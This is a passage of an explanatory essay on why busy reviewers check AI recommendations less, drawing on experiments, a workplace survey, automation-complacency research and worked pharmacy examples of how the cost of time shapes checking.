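The opportunity-cost account suggests another reason. The cockpit session lasted a fixed time, so someone who ignored the instruments gained only a chance to daydream. The medical students worked through nine scenarios at their own pace, for two cinema vouchers and a certificate. Skipping pages let them go home sooner, which is a competing use of time even when there is no other task on the screen.

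An experimenter could test this explanation by making every student stay for an hour regardless of how quickly they finished. If the explanation is right, students should open more reference pages. If they rely on the alerts just as much, the difficulty of checking is the better explanation, or perhaps most students didn't believe the alerts would often be wrong.

Lyell and colleagues also looked at how mentally demanding the students found the work. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that students who missed the dangerous medicine experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught it, although the researchers had expected overloaded students to rely on the alerts. The simplest interpretation is that the students who missed it did less work because they skipped reading the drug information. As with the pharmacist who skips checks, a report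 of easy work doesn't necessarily mean there was little to do.

### Jokes for waiting customers

An experiment with queues comes closer to testing the value of time. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, varied how fast simulated customers arrived and how good an algorithm's advice was. The study had roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, then recommended one of eight others.

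One button both revealed the algorithm's choice and selected it. The algorithm worked from the same four ratings that participants could see, so they could judge its choice for themselves before submitting it. According to the instructions Snyder and colleagues published for the busy condition, participants earned more when the customer liked the joke and received it quickly, and the time counted for each customer included waiting in line. For example, a customer who received a joke after 23.5 seconds and rated it 6.5 brought in 16 cents.

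In the busy condition, a new customer arrived every 8 seconds on average, or 37 to 38 in a five-minute round. A participant who spent 12 seconds on each could serve at most 25. Unserved customers earned the participant nothing, and those who got a joke had waited longer and longer for it. A long line therefore raises ρ, the opportunity cost of time, just as a long queue of orders does for the pharmacist.

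People were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. This agrees with the prediction that a heavier workload makes people accept advice more often when accepting is the quickest option. Participants with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people who had no algorithm, while those with the worse algorithm made slightly worse ones.

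Yet participants with an algorithm got customers through faster than those without one only when the line was busy and the algorithm was the better one, although working faster would have earned them more in every condition. Many must have used the time they could have saved to decide whether to follow the advice. Someone who took the advice purely because time was valuable would not have done that.

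Among people who used the algorithm, those with the busy line and the better algorithm also served customers fastest. If the time people took before accepting advice is a rough measure of checking, they checked least when they were busy and the advice was good.

The checking rule predicts this combination. In the pharmacist's example, where 5% of the recommendations are wrong, raising ρ from 1 to 3 changes the best choice from a full check to no check. If 20% are wrong, the first minute of checking is worth 10 points and the second 6, so a full check is best at both values of ρ. A busy queue should therefore shorten checks of more reliable advice much more than checks of less reliable advice.

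### Busy people also learn faster

The effect of a busy line could also come from feedback. After every customer, the screen showed what the last recommendation had earned. People with a busy line served more customers, so they had more chances to learn that the algorithm was good. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier paper by Snyder, Keppler and Leider, reports that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm, but relied on it more when the load was high. The effect of load grew over time, which the paper attributes to the extra experience and feedback.

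The same paper found that teaching people about the algorithm could increase their reliance on it, particularly when the lesson described its benefits abstractly. So information can raise reliance even if the queue stays the same length. In the final study, people with a busy line and the better algorithm worked especially fast in the later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its advice.

The two explanations differ on when the effect should appear. If only feedback matters, people with busy and quiet lines should rely on the algorithm equally once each has served the same number of customers, say 20. If the value of time also matters, people with a busy line should still rely on it more at that point, and perhaps from the first few customers, before they have learned much.

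A simpler design would have customers arrive at the same rate for everyone but double the speed bonus for half of the participants. This would make time more valuable without adding work, and participants would get extra feedback only by choosing to work faster.

Even that would not test the claim about felt effort. The customers in the line were more of the same work, as in Otto and Daw's experiments, rather than a different use for the participant's attention. The questionnaire at the end covered how people had approached the job and what they thought of the algorithm, but not how effortful or unpleasant they found it.

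### What does a survey of AI oversight tell us?

The best-known workplace evidence on the effort of overseeing AI comes from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. It covered 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Some described a mental fog, slower decisions and headaches, which the researchers named "AI brain fry".

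Workers whose use of AI required close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). Reading and interpreting text from a language model counted as closer oversight than leaving an AI agent to complete administrative tasks. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the workers most at risk were using several tools or overseeing several agents.

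BCG is a consultancy that advises companies on AI, and its *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) lists six authors as BCG's own staff. Axios also mentions researchers from the University of California, Riverside. Which result would suit BCG best is unclear, since a consultancy can sell help both with adopting AI and with the problems AI causes. The survey's questions raise larger problems.

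"More mental effort" could mean that people worked harder or that the work felt worse. Fortune's wording, that workers "expended" more effort, suggests that they worked harder. The fatigue ratings come closer to measuring how bad the work felt, but fatigue at the end of a week is not the same as the effort a person feels during a particular check.

The researchers also assume an explanation in the name "brain fry", which they define as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". On the opportunity-cost account, people can feel the strain well within their capacity if something else is tempting enough. Workers' agreement that they feel foggy doesn't show which explanation is right.

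Oversight is also work, so someone who reads 40 AI drafts a day will report more effort than someone who reads 10, even if neither has anything else to do. To find an effect of competing opportunities, a researcher would have to compare people who do the same amount of oversight but differ in the value of the other work they have waiting.

Differences between jobs could also produce a gap like the one in the survey, even if oversight added nothing to effort. Suppose that half of all workers have jobs with serious consequences and rate their effort at 4 out of 5, while the rest rate theirs at 3. Suppose also that 75% of the first group and 25% of the second have to watch their AI closely. The average rating would then be 3.75 among close overseers and 3.25 among everyone else. That gap of 15% is about as large as the survey's.

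Causation could also run from fatigue to oversight. A tired worker may need to read an AI draft twice, and so describe the job as needing a lot of supervision. And because the survey relied on self-reports, people inclined to complain about work may have given high ratings to everything. Big Medium, a commentary on the article, uses "caused" for the link between close oversight and extra mental effort, but only "predicted" for the links with fatigue and overload. A comparison of survey answers supports only "predicted" for all three.

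Under the opportunity-cost account, a worker with very valuable competing tasks should find each check of AI advice more unpleasant but do fewer checks. The account therefore does not clearly predict that oversight and effort will rise together.

Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports a result more closely related to competing tasks. Workers who said that AI had increased their workload also reported more strain, and people with both oversight and added responsibilities had more outcomes to keep track of. The added strain could reflect the value of the other tasks they could be doing, but it could equally reflect the effort of remembering them all, which would exist even if none were worth doing.

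### When AI creates the competing work

In the experiments, researchers decided how much competing work people had, but workers with AI at a US technology firm of about 200 employees gave themselves more of it. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the firm from April to December 2025. They observed people on site two days a week and conducted about 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

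Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and extended work into more hours of the day, often without being asked. They also did more at once. Ranganathan and Ye, quoted by Willison (2026) in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describe people who wrote code by hand while AI generated another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived old tasks because AI could handle them in the background. Willison, who works with language models himself, recognises the pattern and calls the productivity boost exhausting.

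The 2013 model seems to fit this case well. Before AI, a programmer who stopped to read a colleague's code might have had one or two other things worth doing. Now the programmer can start any of a dozen postponed projects with a short instruction. If people feel effort in proportion to the value of what else they could be doing, a tool that makes other work easier to start should make reading code feel harder.

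The checking rule implies a similar risk with parallel agents, because finished work waiting for its user forms a queue like the pharmacist's. If each idle agent loses 0.6 points of value per minute, and the errors and checks are the same as in the pharmacy, the user should check a piece of work fully when two agents are waiting but accept it unread when five are, even though the agents are no more reliable and no manager has set a deadline.

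Ranganathan and Ye's study doesn't show whether this happens. They watched a single firm over eight months, and its employees may have been unusually keen on AI. They used interviews and observation, which are good for discovering how people work, but the published accounts include no measure of how thoroughly employees checked the AI's output. The exhaustion could come entirely from switching between tasks or from longer hours, rather than from the value of the work left waiting.

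Firms that use agents could collect better evidence fairly easily. Their software can record how many agents were idle when a user opened a piece of work, and how long the user looked at it before accepting it. If the software also varied the order in which finished work arrived, so that the same kind of output sometimes appeared alone and sometimes with four others waiting, the firm could see whether a longer queue shortens the check. To learn whether a longer queue also makes the check more unpleasant, the firm would still have to ask users about checks of a fixed length.

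## Is a busy reviewer wrong to check less?

A busy reviewer isn't necessarily wrong to check less. If checking a recommendation takes time that would do more good elsewhere, the reviewer is right to skip the check, even if the recommendation turns out to be wrong. But this defence works only if the reviewer is roughly right about how much good the time would do on the check and elsewhere, and there are good reasons to think many aren't.

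Researchers had a version of this argument about cockpits and control rooms. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" for poor monitoring of automation. In a passage quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance in its article *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. Someone with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even an ideal observer will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. Under the resulting test, described on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, people are complacent only if they look at something less often than is optimal, given how the system is behaving, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency.

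### How often should anyone look?

To find the optimal rate, we have to put a cost on looking and a cost on not looking. Suppose that an automated routine fails once every 100 minutes on average, and that each failure loses 50 points a minute until someone notices it. Each look takes attention away from other work and loses 1 point. Someone who looks every T minutes therefore loses 1/T points a minute by looking. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so late detection loses 0.01 × 50 × T/2, or T/4 points a minute. The total,

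1/T + T/4,

is smallest when T is 2. Looking every two minutes loses 1 point a minute in all, while looking every minute or every four minutes loses 1.25.

If the other work becomes four times as valuable, each look loses 4 points and the best interval doubles to four minutes. Failures will then go unnoticed for two minutes on average instead of one. The observer will miss seven out of eight faults that clear up by themselves after 30 seconds. A supervisor who counted only the missed faults would think the observer was monitoring badly, even though nobody could do better.

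*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a standard of this kind to a flight simulation with one automated task. Its model measures how efficiently participants divided their attention. In data from an earlier experiment, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than other participants, but they improved over time. Complacency should make monitoring worse as people come to trust the routine, so the paper concludes that complacency doesn't explain their poor performance.

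That model also implies that the best way to monitor doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. But in the calculation above, a routine that fails a quarter as often needs only half as many looks. The two models must treat costs differently, so a person who counts as complacent under one could count as efficient under the other. SKYbrary objects more generally that the optimal rate is very hard to define rigorously. This is probably even harder for AI advice, since few hospitals have decided how many late orders are as bad as one wrong dose.

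A missed failure does harm whatever the sampling rate, and a wrong dose can hurt a patient even if the pharmacist divided their time perfectly. Moray and Inagaki can accept this objection, because their standard still helps a hospital decide what to change. If the pharmacist checks less than an ideal observer would, training or supervision may help. If the pharmacist already checks as much as the queue justifies, a reminder to be careful will only delay the other orders. The hospital would have to hire more staff, send fewer orders or make the advice easier to check.

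Aerossurance also describes a 2012 proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, of the consultancy LR Scandpower, to drop the word "complacency" and ask whether people had perceived the risk and, if so, whether they had tolerated it. A pharmacist who believes the AI is almost never wrong hasn't perceived the risk. One who knows it errs once in 20 orders and clicks anyway has tolerated it, perhaps because somebody else will suffer the consequences.

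### When someone else bears the error

In the pharmacist example, accepting a wrong recommendation loses 100 points, but most of that loss falls on the patient and the hospital. Suppose the pharmacist's own share is 20 points, from paperwork, embarrassment and concern for the patient. Each minute of delay loses the hospital 1 point, and also loses the pharmacist 1 point because the wards complain. As before, one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a two-minute check catches 80% of errors and a one-minute check catches half.

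| Check | Net value to the hospital and patient | Net value to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 |
| Brief | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The hospital wants every order fully checked, while the pharmacist does best by checking nothing, and neither is mistaken about the AI or the time. Many pharmacists would give a patient's injury much more than a fifth of its full weight, and they would check.

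*Delegation and Verification Under AI* presents a general model of this gap. A worker can do a task alone, hand it to the AI and verify the result, or hand it over without verifying. The institution gains more from success than the worker does and bears only part of the worker's effort. Workers who are bad at spotting the AI's errors may then hand over work they would have done better themselves, because it saves them effort. In the model, a better AI can make outcomes worse if weak verifiers start handing over work they used to do by hand. The switch can be abrupt, so two workers with almost the same ability may work in quite different ways.

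To illustrate how to fit the model, the paper uses one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, with and without an AI's assessment. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician read 17 cases correctly without the AI and 15 with it, while the AI alone read 14 correctly. The clinician took 117 seconds per case with the AI and 173 without it.

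The clinician saved nearly a minute per case and got two fewer cases right. On those figures, using the AI is worthwhile if a fully correct reading is worth less than about 18 minutes of the clinician's time. A clinician paid by the case might well accept that exchange, but a patient whose tumour was missed would not. The difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

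### Misjudged time

Even reviewers who care about the right costs may misjudge how long tasks take. In two papers from May 2026, one research team found that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people and 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one study, some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them either alone or with a chatbot.

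| Average per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Time saved | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated fairly accurately how long they would take alone, and the whole error was in their estimates of how long they would take with the chatbot. The actual time saving was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower. Just reading and using its answers took 38 seconds on average, almost as long as people had expected the entire task to take.

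Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In another of the three studies, Yu and colleagues required some people to use the chatbot for their first two tasks and others to work alone. The first group chose the chatbot for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% in the second group. The first group was also more inclined to believe the chatbot was faster.

The second paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), covers 1,237 people, of whom 401 made predictions and 836 did the tasks. Those predicting expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but overall it made no reliable difference to the time taken. The team and the design were nearly the same as in the first paper, so this is not an independent replication.

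One of its tasks was a logic problem that required people to build an argument with the same structure as an example. People expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to understand.

People in the second study also rated the work as less effortful with AI, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, though it took them just as long. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason for the misjudgment, since work that feels easy may seem quick. The result fits the 2013 model, in which felt effort depends on the mental processes a task occupies rather than on how long it takes. But any theory that links felt effort to control would predict the same result, and the researchers did not vary what else the participants could have been doing.

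These participants chose a tool for trivial tasks and were not reviewing advice. But if reviewers and their managers make the same mistake, it could reduce checking by lengthening the queue. Suppose a hospital sends a pharmacist 20 orders an hour because it expects each to take 3 minutes with the AI's help. Ordinary handling actually takes 2 minutes and a full check another 2, so the pharmacist completes only 15 an hour and the queue grows. If each waiting order loses 0.2 points a minute, then once the eighth order joins the queue, each minute loses more than 1.5 points in total and the brief check becomes the better choice. It saves a minute per order, which is just enough for the pharmacist to keep up, so the queue stays at eight for the rest of the shift. The pharmacist is right to shorten the checks, but because the hospital underestimated the time per order by a minute, half of the wrong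 recommendations now get through instead of a fifth.

To earn as much as possible per minute, people have to count both the time they spend on an activity and the time they spend on everything else before it comes up again. In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues propose that humans and animals give too little weight to the time spent outside the activity.

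Suppose the pharmacist spends 3 minutes between checks on labelling and phone calls, which earn no points. A brief check then earns 2.5 points every 4 minutes, or about 0.63 a minute, and a full check earns 4 points every 5 minutes, or 0.8 a minute, so the full check is better. But if those 3 minutes feel like 30 seconds, the brief check seems to earn 1.67 points a minute and the full one 1.6, so the pharmacist picks the brief one. In effect, the pharmacist has overestimated what an ordinary minute earns.

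This hypothesis would explain why animals are nearly perfect at deciding whether to accept a single offer of food, but too often choose a small reward soon over a larger one later. To decide on a single offer, an animal only has to compare the offer's reward rate with the rate elsewhere, and it can know both rates while misjudging how its time divides between them. If reviewers are like this, they should decide correctly whether to check but make their checks too short. Sutlief and colleagues reach their conclusion by analysing equations and known patterns of behaviour, so applying it to reviewers is speculative.

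### An unknown error rate

Current AI models differ widely in how often they are wrong, and a model that is excellent on common drugs may be poor on rare ones. A pharmacist whose hospital has just switched systems may have little idea of the new error rate. At a price of time of 1, checking is worthwhile if more than 2% of recommendations are wrong. The pharmacist can't tell from a morning of 20 correct recommendations whether the error rate is above 2%, since such a morning would happen 36% of the time with an error rate of 5% and 82% of the time with a rate of 1%.

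Reviewers learn the error rate mainly from the errors they catch, so they can get stuck in a habit that their own experience seems to confirm. Suppose the true rate is 5% and two pharmacists each take the share of orders in which they find errors as the error rate. One does full checks and finds errors in 4% of orders. At that rate, a full check has a net value of 1.2 and a brief one 1.0, so this pharmacist keeps doing full checks. The other does brief checks and finds errors in 2.5% of orders. At that rate, a full check has a net value of zero and a brief one 0.25, so this pharmacist keeps doing brief checks.

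A busy week could put the first pharmacist in the second one's position. After a few hundred brief checks, which miss half of the errors, the AI would seem more reliable than before, and the pharmacist might keep checking briefly after the queue had gone. This would come from a reasonable response to incomplete evidence, although it would look like a bad habit or misplaced trust. The pharmacist could avoid it by doubling the number of errors found to account for those missed.

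Aerossurance's article describes railway workers who learned the wrong lesson from a lucky outcome. In May 2015, a team near Doncaster walked back from a site without having the trains stopped, and nothing happened. After lunch they assumed they could safely do it again, and a train nearly hit them. The team agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. In Innes-Jones's terms, they had misperceived the risk.

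A reviewer who doesn't know the error rate can estimate it by thoroughly checking a random sample of recommendations, including ones that look fine. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on AI and office work, also recommends auditing samples, but because reviewing everything wears people out. It also suggests that people take turns verifying and regularly write drafts themselves.

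Sampling is not always the best way to catch errors, however. With 20 minutes for 20 orders, the pharmacist could gain 50 points by checking every order briefly, but only 40 by checking half of them fully. Sampling is better if the first minute of a check reveals little. For example, if a slow login meant that a brief check caught only 30% of errors, 20 brief checks would gain 30 points, while 10 full checks would still gain 40.

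### Making the advice easier to check

If people skip checks because checks take too much effort, easier checks should reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in most of their five maze studies, which involved 731 people in total. Designers had hoped that an AI's explanations would help people notice its wrong answers, but in earlier experiments explanations had left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. To explain this, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that checking the explanation in those experiments had often taken about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check an AI's explanation of its answer about a passage, people had to read the explanation as well as the passage.

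Each maze had four possible exits and was a grid of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. For some participants, it also highlighted its route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route always went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the route to see whether it went through one.

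The first study had 340 participants, and half of them saw the highlighted route. Those who didn't see it accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. The route reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no reliable difference in easy or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in medium mazes too, so the saving in effort may have to be large before people change what they do.

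Two further studies varied how easy the explanation was to check. In one version, the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace on the maze themselves. In another, the part of the route beyond the illegal crossing was blue, so the mistake stood out. The easier an explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. In the last study, 76 people made choices that showed how much money an explanation was worth to them. They valued an explanation more when it was easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

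Together with the effect of a larger bonus, these results are strong evidence that overreliance is partly a choice, which depends on how much effort checking takes and how much people gain from it. The other studies, like the bonus study, don't test the opportunity-cost account, because their flat pay of $4 for about 20 minutes gave everyone the same incentive to finish early.

The mazes were also a favorable test of explanations, because every wrong route contained a visible mistake. When an AI recommends the wrong dose, its explanation may be coherent but rely on last month's kidney test. The pharmacist would then need to see the date of the test, and an explanation that left it out would not make the check any quicker.

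### Stakes, rewards and protected time

With 15 orders waiting, the value of time in the pharmacy is 3 and no check is worthwhile. Under the checking rule, the hospital could restore the full check by cutting either the time it takes or the value of time to a third, or by tripling the pharmacist's stake in the outcome. All three changes lead to the same decision but affect everyone else differently.

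If the full check takes 40 seconds, it still gains 4 points and loses only 2 through delay to other orders, instead of 6, so the hospital comes out ahead. Tripling the stakes for the pharmacist is riskier. A severe enough penalty could make a missed error feel like a loss of 300 points when the real loss is 100. The pharmacist would then check every order fully, each time gaining 4 points for the hospital and losing 6 through delay. Raising a reviewer's personal stakes helps until the reviewer's loss from a missed error equals the total loss to everyone, and does harm beyond that. In the earlier example, where the pharmacist bore only 20 points of the loss and time was valued at 1, raising that share to 70 would restore the full check.

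The hospital could also reward pharmacists for the act of checking. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, paying for verification that the institution can observe leads more workers to verify and reduces the harm from careless delegation. But software can record that a chart was opened more easily than it can record that someone read it, so a pharmacist paid for each chart opened may open charts without reading them.

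Protected review time is time in which a reviewer has no other work to do. A hospital can easily provide it in name only. If the hospital stops counting checking time against the pharmacist's targets, the pharmacist has less reason to hurry, but the 15 patients wait even longer. To reduce what is lost while the pharmacist checks, someone else has to take over the queue. At 20 orders an hour, full checks gain 80 points and take 40 minutes, so bringing in a second pharmacist is worthwhile if 40 minutes of their time is worth less than 80 points.

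| Change | Closest evidence | Did people have competing work? |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker checks | Less overreliance in hard mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | No |
| Higher personal stakes | Less overreliance with a larger bonus (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | No |
| Rewards for checking | A mathematical model (*Delegation and Verification Under AI*) | Not applicable |
| Protected review time | Experiments that added or removed other tasks | Yes, but nobody was protecting time to review AI advice |

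The indirect evidence on protected time is mixed. People in the flight simulation were good at catching the automation's failures when monitoring was their only job. But the medical students followed wrong alerts about as often without interruptions as with them. Protected time may not help someone who sees no reason to use it for checking.

Another possibility is to force people to spend the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. People accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted correct advice less often. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* leaves open whether any design of the checking process can overcome the limits of sustained monitoring, and argues that reorganising the work may matter at least as much.

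If the strict version of the opportunity-cost account is right, protected time is also the only one of these changes that should make the same two minutes of checking feel easier. A hospital could test this by assigning the second pharmacist to randomly chosen shifts and asking the first to rate their effort after checks of a fixed length.
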